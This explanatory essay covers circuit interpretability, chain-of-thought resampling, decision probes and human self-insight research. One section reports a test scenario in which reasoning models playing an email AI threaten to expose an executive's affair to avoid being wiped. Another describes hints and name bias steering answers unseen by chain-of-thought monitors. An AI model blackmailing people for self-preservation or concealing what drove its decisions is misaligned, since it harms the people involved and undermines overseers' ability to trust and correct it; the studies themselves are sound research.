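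This measure covers only what makes the model favour "have" over "has", so the 200 neurons explain why the verb is plural but not why the model produces a verb at all. Chughtai and colleagues criticise earlier circuit research for this kind of comparison because it ignores whatever makes an answer of the right type likely. Tracing how the neurons connect is also harder than counting them. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between the leading neurons to reach 80% circuit faithfulness.

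Their other main example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which takes two steps to answer. In the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, the researchers found 257 neurons with a sizeable influence on the answer. They chose 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

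They then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the labels. With the "Texas" group suppressed, the model named the capital of a different state. Adjusting a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tried. Subtraction was much more redundant, since most answers survived the removal of a whole type of heuristic. The steps here also follow an order, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, while a bag of heuristics has no order. But the picture is this neat partly because it leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons.

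Another approach is to train a model so that its circuits are small. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the connections between their parts to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand connections was nonzero. For a set of 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about a sixteenth of the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

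The circuit that closes a quotation has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the text, where the model must predict the matching mark. This is about as close as such research has come to a short, complete explanation.

A circuit with few parts can still use an inexact method. Another of the circuits decides whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two, and it uses a single heuristic, where a bag of heuristics would use hundreds. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and checks whether the average is high enough to call for two. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of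 similar ability.

Models like these need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the strongest systems. Even in these models, circuits for harder tasks spread some concepts over several parts. The researchers also accept that more capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

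### "Sparse" still means dozens or hundreds

Changing a few units inside a model can also be enough to make it perform a whole task. A model shown ten English words with their French translations will usually translate the next word, but may not do so without the examples. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, looked for small sets of units that would produce such behaviour without any examples. Across 12 tasks and three models, adjusting between 1 and 64 units in the attention heads, fewer than 0.1% of the total, was typically enough.

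This shows what can trigger a task, but not what normally triggers it. The researchers also adjusted the strength of each change to get the best result, so the model may never produce that combination on its own.

The experiments also show the limits of adding up contributions. In the translation task, some of the units with the highest predicted benefit made the right word less likely. The best strength for one unit could also depend on the strength of another, because a change in an early layer alters what later layers receive.

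| Study | Task | What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | verb agreement | neurons | about 200 |
| Arora and colleagues | capital of the state containing Dallas | neurons | 257, or 23 after selection by hand |
| Ernst and colleagues | switching on a task | units in attention heads | 1 to 64 |
| Gao and colleagues | closing a quotation mark | neurons and other small parts | 12 |

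Researchers call these circuits sparse because they are tiny fractions of a network. But 200 is a large number for someone who wants to know why a model made a particular decision. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The figures also depend on the threshold the researchers chose. The 257 neurons in the Dallas example are those that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely answers. A lower threshold would have included more.

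### The number of causes depends on the unit

The rows of the table also give counts of different things. Arora and colleagues count a neuron again for every word at which it matters, while Gao and colleagues count it once for the whole text. The choice of unit can matter far more than this difference. In the verb experiment, Arora and colleagues measured the same layers in two ways, first treating each neuron's activation as a unit, then treating each position in the layer's output, a list of numbers, as a unit. Circuits made of output positions had to be about 100 times larger to do equally well.

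The model, sentences and computation were the same in both cases. Each neuron writes to many positions in the output, so an influence concentrated in a few activations is spread thinly across those positions. Someone who looked only at the output positions might have concluded that verb agreement has a vast number of tiny causes.

Many researchers prefer learned features as their units. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, finds these features by learning to rebuild a layer's state from as few of them as possible. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of these features, but only when they ranked the neurons with a better method. The measured size of a circuit therefore depends on the ranking method as well as the unit.

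The larger the units we count in, the fewer there are. The Dallas answer can be correctly described as involving 257 neurons, six labelled groups or two steps of reasoning. Similarly, the licence in the interview example was a single consideration even though it was spread over 300 neurons. A label such as "Texas" is worth using as a unit if changing the whole group has the effect we would expect from the label, as it did in the Dallas example. Maar's rules for turning over discs failed a similar test.

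How concentrated the cause of a behaviour is also depends on the task. Verb agreement depends on one fact about the subject, so a compact circuit is not very surprising, whereas subtraction requires picking out one number among hundreds. Even for a single intervention, the answer can depend on whether we count units or layers. Ernst and colleagues got much better results from a small number of changes when they spread them over several layers than when they confined them to one, so the cause of the behaviour was highly concentrated in a few units but spread across layers.

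## Does written-out reasoning show what tipped the decision?

Reasoning models write out their thinking, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Some chains contain a sentence that tipped the decision, and looking for it seems easier than ranking thousands of neurons. But the sentences that sound decisive are often not the ones that change the outcome, and an influence that does change it may leave nothing in the text that a reader would notice.

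### Running the rest of the text again

A reasoning model chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different chains of reasoning and different answers. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain is a poor guide to what caused an answer. They use resampling instead, which means cutting the chain at a chosen sentence, keeping everything before the cut, and having the model write the rest again, typically 100 times. They estimate the sentence's effect by comparing the outcomes when it is present with the outcomes when the model writes something different in its place.

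Suppose 60 of 100 continuations recommend an interview when the sentence is there, and 45 of 100 when the model has written something else. The sentence seems to raise the chance of an interview by 15 percentage points. Luck alone could easily produce a difference of 7 points between two sets of 100 runs, so detecting a small effect takes far more runs, or pooling results from many similar sentences.

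The comparison gets harder when the model repeats a deleted idea. If the sentence "The job is mid-level" is deleted from the third line, the model may write the same thing in the tenth, and the sentence will appear to have had no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore resample again from wherever the idea returns, until it no longer does, and call the number of rounds needed the idea's "resilience". They can then measure the effect using only the continuations in which the idea never appears.

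The main drawback is the amount of computation required. A chain of 50 sentences with 100 continuations for each takes 5,000 runs, so Macar and colleagues recommend the method for later analysis and not for monitoring a model as it works. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticizes an earlier resampling method of Bogdan's for the same reason, and also because it doesn't trace how one sentence influenced another.

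### A professor's hint

Macar and colleagues studied how a hint influences a model's answer when the chain of thought never mentions the hint. They gave multiple-choice exam questions to DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized open model. They asked each question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a hint favouring a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose the hinted option more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

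They then put the first sentence of that chain into a prompt that contained the question but no hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. Any effect of the hint on the answer now had to come through the sentences the model had written when the hint was in its prompt.

Two invented chains of 40 sentences show what the results could have looked like.

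| Sentences moved to the prompt without a hint | Hinted answers, gradual chain | Hinted answers, chain with a turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 25% | 11% |
| 20 | 45% | 12% |
| 30 | 70% | 93% |
| 40 | 98% | 98% |

In the chain with a turning point, something between the 21st and the 30th sentence decides the answer, perhaps a misremembered date, and a reader who found it would know what tipped the decision. The real chains mostly resembled the gradual one. The share of hinted answers rose over the course of the text, usually without a jump at any one sentence, and the model rarely went back on the earlier reasoning it was continuing, even though it could no longer see the hint.

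Some of this climb was inevitable, because the researchers chose chains that ended in the hinted answer, and by the last sentence the text nearly gives that answer. The shape of the climb is the informative part, but the evidence for it comes from a single model and one hand-picked chain per question.

Across all the chains collected for these questions, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Reasoning models tend to write "Wait" when they stop to question a step, so the hint seems to work partly by keeping the model from raising doubts. Someone reading a single chain couldn't tell that a doubt was missing.

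### Nudged reasoning or a cover story

Macar and colleagues use the term "nudged reasoning" for the way a hint can sway a model's answer. As the model works towards an answer, it makes many small choices, such as which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to go back and check. On their account, the hint biases these choices slightly, and the effects add up. The more familiar account is that the model settles on the hinted answer when it sees the hint and then writes a cover story for it.

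A student who has heard that the teacher favours B might write down B and invent the working. Or she might work through the problem honestly but stop checking as soon as her working points to B. Nudged reasoning is like the second case. Her page may contain no lie for the teacher to find, and Macar and colleagues expect anyone who monitors a model's reasoning for signs of deception to face the same difficulty.

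They support their account with an earlier finding that such hints leave the model's answer unchanged more than 80% of the time, which would be odd if the model simply adopted them. They also accept that hinted chains are partly rationalisations. Moving the text to a new prompt can't settle how far this is true, since a persuasive rationalisation for B would also sway a model that had never seen the hint. The experiment shows that the sentences can change the answer, but it is harder to establish whether the model needed them when it first wrote them.

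*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) gives some evidence that written reasoning is a cover story. Mirtaheri and Belkin gave questions that contained hints to three open models with no more than about 8 billion parameters, and considered only chains of reasoning that didn't mention the hint. Before a model had written any reasoning, they used probes on its internal state to predict whether it would switch to the hinted answer. The probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, after it had read the whole chain.

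A good forecast doesn't prove that the model has already decided, however. A hint is more likely to sway a model that is unsure of the answer, and a probe could detect that uncertainty before the hint has any effect. Mirtaheri and Belkin also found that probes could identify the option the hint favoured at the start of the reasoning and near the end, but hardly better than chance in the middle. This fits the hint nudging the model at least as well as it fits the model holding a fixed answer throughout, although the probes may have missed such an answer in the middle.

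### A name on a résumé

Macar and colleagues used a related method to study bias in hiring. They asked Qwen3-8B, another open model, whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They changed the name on the résumé to suggest a Black or White woman or man and left the rest the same. They kept eight prompts on which the model's answers varied, averaging 46.3% "yes", because resampling can't measure anything when every run ends the same way.

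For each résumé and name, they generated 500 chains and resampled once from every sentence. One continuation reveals very little about one sentence, so they sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters of similar meaning and averaged within each:

effect of a cluster = average of (chance of "yes" after the sentence − chance of "yes" before it)

The effects were small. The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance the most, by 7.5 percentage points. The researchers suggest that it reminds the model that it is not yet hiring anyone and can apply a lower standard. "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered the chance the most, by 5.9 points, apparently because the skill is irrelevant to the job. Most of the other sentences they list as strongest moved the chance by 1 to 3 points.

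The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect on whether the model refused, although 99% of the chains that contained it ended in a refusal. The earlier text had already determined the outcome by the time the model wrote it. A reader who looked for the sentence most closely associated with refusals would have picked one that had little influence on the decision.

The researchers then compared the Black woman's name with the White man's, because earlier research had found the largest difference between these two. Sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often under the Black woman's name. The correlation was 0.25, so a cluster's effect accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how much its frequency differed between the names.

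Macar and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the bias passed through the text. Suppose that the interview rates for the two names differ by 10 points, but by only 2.25 points after accounting for the kinds of sentence in each chain. The sentences then account for 77.5% of the gap, which is the average they found across the eight résumés. The result was statistically significant for only five of the résumés.

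This calculation didn't use resampling, so it shows that the sentences were correlated with the name and the decision, not that they caused the decision. A cluster of sentences like "Therefore, the answer is no" could account for much of the gap without having influenced the decision. Still, the result suggests how a bias can work in a text that never mentions it. Each sentence is about the job or the candidate's record, and many would pass as reasons, but the bias is in how often each one appears, which takes hundreds of chains to see.

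### Blackmail, and a motive that does no work

Other decisions depend on particular steps in the text. In a test scenario adapted from research at Anthropic, a model plays Alex, an AI system that reads a company's email. Alex learns that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is hiding an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. Models sometimes threaten to expose him. Macar and colleagues took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, sorted the sentences by function, and resampled each sentence 100 times.

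The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two distributions of outcomes are, and is 0 when they are the same. By this measure, sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival," had effects of only 0.001 to 0.003. In a choice between two outcomes, an effect of 0.002 would move the probability of one from 50% to about 53%. These sentences were also the easiest to remove, since the idea stopped reappearing after one to four rounds of resampling. Adding more of them made almost no difference.

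Planning sentences, such as one that proposes an email to Kyle threatening to reveal the affair, had larger effects and were harder to remove. On a simpler measure, in which the researchers replaced each sentence only once, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. The difference emerged only when they accounted for ideas that reappeared after being removed.

A stated motive can therefore have little effect on the decision. Removing the model's declaration that survival comes first leaves the threat almost as likely, even though the declaration seems to explain it. The model may still have a tendency to protect itself, since Macar and colleagues examined only the text, and such a tendency could shape the planning sentences without being stated. They present the result as suggestive, and it comes from one scenario. A sentence can also tip the decision without giving a reason for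 it. The model commits itself in the sentence that proposes the threatening email, but that sentence doesn't justify the threat.

The researchers also inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns, to see whether they would deter the model from blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains changed the outcome little. Sentences the model had produced at that point during resampling had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Earlier experiments that edited chains by hand may therefore have underestimated how much the text matters. Resampled sentences may not have larger effects in every task, though. In maths problems, 32% of them had no visible effect on the text immediately after them, compared with 9% of the handwritten ones.

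### Decisions that come before the reasoning

If nearly every run from the same prompt ends the same way, no sentence in the reasoning has much room to change the decision. This seems to be common when models decide whether to refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open reasoning models on thousands of harmful and harmless requests. They trained a probe on each model's internal state at the first word of its reasoning to predict whether the final response would be a refusal.

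The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.95. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen case of compliance, so guessing would score 0.5. The first word predicted refusal much less well, so the internal state held information that the text did not.

Ri and colleagues also cut each chain after its first fifth and generated eight final responses from that point. They measured how much the responses disagreed, on a scale from 0, if all were alike, to 1, if half were refusals. The average was below 0.2 for every model, and 0.2 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5. Between 15% and 34% of the chains contained at least one swing between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. About three quarters of these swings occurred at points from which at least 95% of the runs already ended the same way. The few swings that had a significant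 effect nearly always pushed in the direction that the text suggested.

These findings conflict with the hint experiment less than they seem to. Macar and colleagues deliberately chose questions and résumés where the outcome was open, whereas Ri and colleagues included many requests where it may never have been in doubt. Ri and colleagues point out that deciding early is not a flaw when the request is clear. They also used models of moderate size and studied only one kind of decision.

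An early signal in a model's internal state can cause a decision as well as predict it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this with two open models deciding whether to use a software tool. They took the average difference between a model's internal states before it used a tool and before it chose not to, then added this difference to the state during new runs. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. An unrelated adjustment of similar size reversed none.

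In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool controlled the volume. Without the researchers' intervention, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With it, the model reasoned that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) saw models support a reversed answer with invented facts, including that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In these cases, the written reasoning is a false account of what tipped the decision, though the researchers provoked it.

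Models don't always have an answer before they write out their reasoning. Cox and colleagues could predict most answers before the reasoning began, but their probes did markedly worse on logical deduction, where writing out the steps also helped the models most. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models could give the right answer after the first step on fewer than 5% of the school maths problems they eventually got right. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that choose between acting and holding back. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, probes did little better than a prediction from the text alone, but at the end they were almost perfect.

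Two larger open models show the same dependence on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how well probes could predict a model's final answer from its internal state with how well another model could predict it from the text so far. On exam questions that mainly test recall, the probes identified the answer long before the other model could. On graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of the two methods rose almost together for DeepSeek-R1, and less closely for GPT-OSS 120B.

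DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did contain a turning point on one recall question, about what a print statement would output in Python 3. The model at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At the 38th step it noted the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's reading moved to another option. A programmer could give that step as the reason for the answer.

Probes can also mislead, because one that seems to detect a decision may only be detecting the next few words. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes at the same points in the reasoning, one to predict the option the model was about to mention and one to predict its final answer. In a made-up logic task, just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong option, the first probe identified that option 97% of the time, while the second identified the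 final answer only 22% of the time, barely better than guessing. On exam questions, however, with a different model and a different type of probe, the final answer was easier to predict than the next option mentioned. The problem is also less serious for probes used before the model has written anything, when it is not yet about to name an answer.

### A small word at the start

Sometimes an early word that has nothing to do with the question makes a large difference. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied models from the same family as the one in the hint experiment. These models either go straight through the steps or stop to check and revise. Changing only the opening word to "Okay" or "Alright" reliably produced the checking style, with much longer chains of reasoning and better results on maths.

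The models often started in the wrong style for the task. They worked straight through arithmetic in unfamiliar number systems, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, but starting with "Okay" instead improved performance by up to 60%. When asked for the capital of a country, they tended to reason at length, and did better when they began with "To" and kept the answer short. Starting with "Okay" can therefore help cause a right answer without being a reason for it.

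Nguyen and colleagues trace this to the training data, which mixed reasoning chains from two systems with different styles and did not indicate when to use each. A model trained on such a mixture has to choose a style before it knows which will work, and it seems to choose based on weak cues. Models trained differently may depend less on their first word.

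## Can people say what moved them when they judge by many cues?

People's accounts of their decisions are hard to check, but psychologists have compared them with people's actual choices since the 1960s. People who judge by many cues usually know roughly which cues mattered most, but they often name others that had little measurable effect. The method behind most of this evidence uses only the cases a judge sees and the resulting judgments, so it also works for language models. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) proposes studying these models by asking them about their decisions.

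### Recovering a judge's weights

The method is policy capturing, also known as judgment analysis. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace it to Hammond, who used a model by his teacher Egon Brunswik to study how clinicians use information. A researcher gives a judge many cases that vary on the same cues, records the judgments, and finds the weights that best reproduce them as a sum:

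judgment ≈ constant + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

where c is the value of a cue and w its attribute weight. The researcher then asks the judge how much each cue counted. Report accuracy is how closely the two sets of weights match.

Suppose an employer rates eight applicants.

| Experience | Reference | Clear letter | Rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 2 |
| no | no | yes | 2 |
| no | yes | no | 3 |
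| no | yes | yes | 3 |
| yes | no | no | 6 |
| yes | no | yes | 6 |
| yes | yes | no | 7 |
| yes | yes | yes | 9 |

Applicants with experience average 7.0 and those without average 2.5, so the weight of experience is 4.5. The same subtraction gives 1.5 for a reference and 0.5 for a clear letter. These weights are 69%, 23% and 8% of their total. When asked to divide 100 points among the cues, the employer gives 40 to experience and 30 each to the reference and the letter.

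She has overstated the letter's weight almost fourfold. Her stated weights still correlate at 0.97 with the fitted ones, because a correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Researchers could therefore truthfully report either that she exaggerates minor cues or that she knows her weights very well.

The letter made no difference to most applicants. It added two points for the applicant who also had experience and a reference, and the model's weight of 0.5 averages this effect over everyone. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) calls such models paramorphic because they have the same general shape as a person's policy, although the mental process may be different. A neuron's contribution, by contrast, is part of the computation itself.

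### Doctors who named ten cues and used four

Evans, Harries and colleagues, in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), applied the method to 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England. On a computer, each doctor saw 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol and marked, from 0% to 100%, how likely they were to prescribe a drug to lower it. The screen showed 13 cues for each patient, including diabetes, smoking, occupation and personality. The researchers generated the cue values at random, with almost no correlation between cues, which makes the weights easier to separate but the patients less lifelike.

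Afterwards the doctors rated from 0 to 10 how much each cue had affected their decisions, and said in which direction. The ratings below combine the two, so they run from −10 to 10, and a negative number means the cue made a prescription less likely. Fitted weights run from −1 to 1. The researchers had usable judgments from 33 doctors and ratings from 34.

| Cue | Doctors with a significant fitted weight | Mean fitted weight | Doctors who said it counted | Median stated rating |
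|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 31 | 0.38 | 34 | 9.0 |
| Diabetes | 22 | 0.15 | 31 | 7.0 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 16 | 0.17 | 27 | 6.0 |
| Smoking | 14 | −0.09 | 30 | −3.5 |
| High blood pressure | 8 | 0.06 | 32 | 6.0 |
| Family history of heart disease | 7 | 0.06 | 31 | 7.0 |
| Signs of arteriosclerosis | 6 | 0.09 | 28 | 6.0 |

On average, doctors claimed to have used about ten of the 13 cues, but about four had significant weights in their judgments. Harries also found an average of four in her thesis, which covered several kinds of medical judgment. Doctors were usually right when they said a cue had not counted, but much less reliable when they said one had.

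These figures support the common belief that people report more cues than they use, but the significance test often misses cues that count a little. With 130 cases, if a weighted sum explains half the variation in a doctor's ratings, a weight has to reach about 0.13 to be significant. A doctor who gave ten minor cues a true weight of 0.1 each would appear to use about three of them. Arteriosclerosis has a mean weight of 0.09 although only six doctors had significant weights for it, which suggests that some of the others gave it a small weight.

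In the same data, the doctors' self-reports also look more accurate if we compare patterns of weights instead of counting cues. Calculated from the published averages, the correlation between the mean fitted weights and the median stated ratings is about 0.8. But averages can hide individual doctors' mistakes, and Harries describes the match between each doctor's stated and fitted policies as moderate.

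Harries tested several explanations for the mismatch. She rejected the idea that the doctors knew their policies but couldn't put them into words, and the idea that fitting a simple sum had created the pattern artificially. The weights the doctors stated resembled the information they chose to look at more than the information that changed their judgments. A doctor who says that family history counted may be correctly remembering that she checked it, even if it didn't change her judgment.

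In another test, reported in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 family doctors only had to pick out their own policy from a set that included their colleagues', without describing it. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one the researchers had fitted to their judgments.

The interviews did reveal reasons that the weights couldn't. Eleven doctors were significantly less likely to treat smokers and three were more likely. Of the eleven, some thought the drug would be wasted because smoking was the greater danger, some hoped that withholding it would make the patient quit, and others saw no point in helping people who wouldn't help themselves. All three reasons could produce the same negative weight, but a patient would want to dispute each one differently.

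### Two stockbrokers and the meaning of a high dividend

Fitted weights can also make people seem to use fewer cues than they do. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) asked two stockbrokers to rate 128 imaginary companies on a nine-point scale from "strongly recommend not buying" to "strongly recommend buying". Each company was described by 11 factors, each of which was either high or low, or trending up or down. Broker A had chosen these factors as the fewest he could comfortably base a recommendation on.

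Only six of the 11 factors had a significant direct effect on Broker A's ratings. Slovic found this striking, because the broker had given an elaborate rationale for including each one. But four of the other five factors appeared in interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. The only factor with no detectable influence was the number of shares outstanding, and the same was true of Broker B.

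Dividend yield, the yearly dividend as a percentage of the share price, moved Broker A's rating by only 0.11 points on average. But a high yield counted in a company's favour when profit margins were falling and against it when they were rising, a pattern that a single weight would have hidden. When Slovic showed him the pattern, the broker explained that a good dividend partly makes up for poor prospects, whereas a growing company that pays one may not be investing enough in its growth.

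A few of each broker's five interactions may be flukes, since testing 55 pairs of factors at the usual threshold would produce about three by chance. But two of the interactions appeared for both brokers in almost the same form, so chance is unlikely to explain them all.

Slovic also asked the brokers to divide 100 points among the factors. Broker A's points were very close to a measure based on how far each factor moved his average rating, and Broker B's were less close. Both sets of points were far from a second measure, based on the share of variation that each factor explained. Slovic concluded that the first was the better measure of importance if experts have some insight into their weights. The match with the first measure is therefore weaker evidence of insight than it seems, because Slovic used that match to help choose the measure.

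The two brokers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.32, although Broker A had recruited Broker B because he thought they chose stocks in similar ways. A plain sum of the factors' separate effects explained most of the variation in each broker's ratings, 72% for Broker A and 80% for Broker B. Interactions between factors added 7% and 5%.

### Why a crude sum can beat an expert

A sum that can reproduce most of an expert's judgments might also be able to replace them. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews research on predicting a numerical outcome, such as a student's later grades, from numerical cues. Sums with statistically fitted weights predicted better than the intuition of trained professionals. Dawes adds evidence that sums with unfitted weights, including equal weights, also did better.

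Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, describes one of Dawes's examples, a rule that predicts a couple are happy if they have sex more often than they argue. In a colleague's data, the rule was right about all 12 unhappy couples and 28 of the 30 happy ones. The sample is tiny, although small later studies reached the same conclusion.

Equal weights do well partly because many different sets of weights give nearly the same ranking. Suppose the ideal weights for three cues are 3, 2 and 1, but we weight them equally. If the cues are on the same scale and unrelated to one another, the equally weighted total has a correlation of 0.93 with the ideal total. If each pair of cues has a correlation of 0.5, as test scores and school grades might, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.98.

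Fitted weights also reflect chance features of the sample used to fit them. In *Robustness of equal weights*, Cook (2013) quotes Daniel Kahneman's summary of Dawes, that an equal-weights formula is likely to predict new cases as accurately as the regression that best fit the original sample. A formula also gives the same answer for the same case every time, while a tired expert may not.

Slovic's brokers read some cues in the light of others, but Dawes's evidence suggests that in many prediction tasks doing so doesn't make experts more accurate than simply adding up the cues. This counts against one possible defence of the holistic judgments that courts often accept from judges and police officers, which is that weighing everything together captures something a sum would miss. The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further and argue that experts making high-stakes judgments would often do better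 to ignore most of the evidence and use a simple formula.

The evidence covers measurable outcomes and cues already expressed as numbers. People still have to choose the cues and decide which way each one counts. If equal weights are good enough, a person who names the right cues and directions but gets the weights wrong has still given most of what is needed to predict the outcome. But she hasn't accurately described how she made her decision, and someone she turned down may care more about that.

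### Plausible causes

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) offers a famous explanation for why people credit the wrong cues, which is that they may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses. In the evidence it reviewed, people were sometimes unaware of something that had influenced them, or of their own response. In other cases they knew about both but not that one had affected the other.

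According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a response by judging whether something would be a plausible cause of it. A shopper might take the last of several identical scarves because it is the last one she handles, but say that she preferred the feel of the wool, since few people think of position as a reason to choose a scarf. On this account, people's explanations are right only when the real cause also seems plausible. Something similar may be true of people who stick to a moral verdict after running out of arguments for it.

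The doctors' answers partly fit this account. Family history and arteriosclerosis are textbook risk factors for heart disease, so a doctor could easily assume they had affected her decisions. Harries also found support for the idea that doctors' stated policies reflect how they think they should decide.

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) is a critical review that covers judgment by many cues. Newell and Shanks argue that research has not established any significant role for unconscious influences on decisions. Whether an influence counts as unconscious depends largely on how an experimenter measures awareness. A shopper who doesn't mention a scarf's position when explaining her choice may not know that it influenced her, but she may also have forgotten it or thought it too silly to mention.

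Evans and colleagues reduced this problem by asking about every cue on a list immediately after the task. The doctors' typical error also differed from the shopper's. They mostly claimed influences that the researchers couldn't detect. It was uncommon for a doctor to deny the influence of a cue that had affected the prescription, so the study is weak evidence for unconscious influences on their decisions.

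McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) share Newell and Shanks's doubts about an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", a hidden system that makes sophisticated decisions for us. But they warn that readers might wrongly infer from Newell and Shanks's review that unconscious influences don't exist, when it shows only that the evidence that they play an important role is poor.

### Choosing homes and films

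The best recent evidence comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), whose *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* argues that studies from the 1970s and 1980s underestimated people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone uses a weighted sum of all the cues. Someone who chooses a home by size alone, and says so, would be right about her choices but could seem wrong if researchers fitted a weighted sum to them.

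In each of three studies, the researchers recruited 300 people in the US and analysed data from about 240 of them. Each person made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two studies used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

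After the choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used any of three shortcuts: deciding by a single attribute, giving every attribute that counts the same weight, or noting only which option is better on each attribute, ignoring by how much. The researchers then fitted models with and without these shortcuts to each person's choices. Only 40% of participants seemed to use the full weighted sum.

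| Result | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Counting only each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who reported their use of all three shortcuts correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

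These correlations are high, but the task suited accurate reporting because about half the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, and most of them could say which. Only 15% used a single attribute with films, so the film study is a closer comparison for decisions made by many weak cues. Its correlations were lower, but people's reports were still far better than guesses. The last row is also well above the one in six expected by chance, although most people got at least one shortcut wrong.

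People might have reported matching weights without looking inward, by inferring them from the choices they remembered or from general ideas about what people want in a home. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each of about 210 observers in two further studies all the choices of one earlier participant, and paid them more for more accurate guesses about that person's weights. The average correlation was lower for observers than for the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

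If Nisbett and Wilson were right that people explain themselves much as an outsider would, observers should have done about as well as the people choosing. They did worse, which suggests that people know something about their choices that the choices don't reveal. This might be direct awareness or knowledge of their own past preferences. Morris and colleagues think the second explanation is less likely, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they accept that they haven't ruled it out.

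The results for the weights surprised specialists. The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. On average, they predicted that 36% of people would identify all their own shortcuts, which was almost exactly right.

People's accuracy in reporting how they weighted the cues ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the researchers' questionnaires or tests predicted it reliably. People who thought of themselves as insightful were no more accurate. Someone's confidence in an explanation is therefore little help in deciding whether to believe it.

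Farber (2026) reports a much worse result for food. 471 people each made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, and only 12.9% correctly identified the attribute estimated from their choices to be most important. Guessing would be right about 11% of the time. But 27 choices are very few for estimating nine weights, and simulations by Morris and colleagues indicated that they needed about 100 choices, so some of the people who seemed to be wrong about themselves may have been right.

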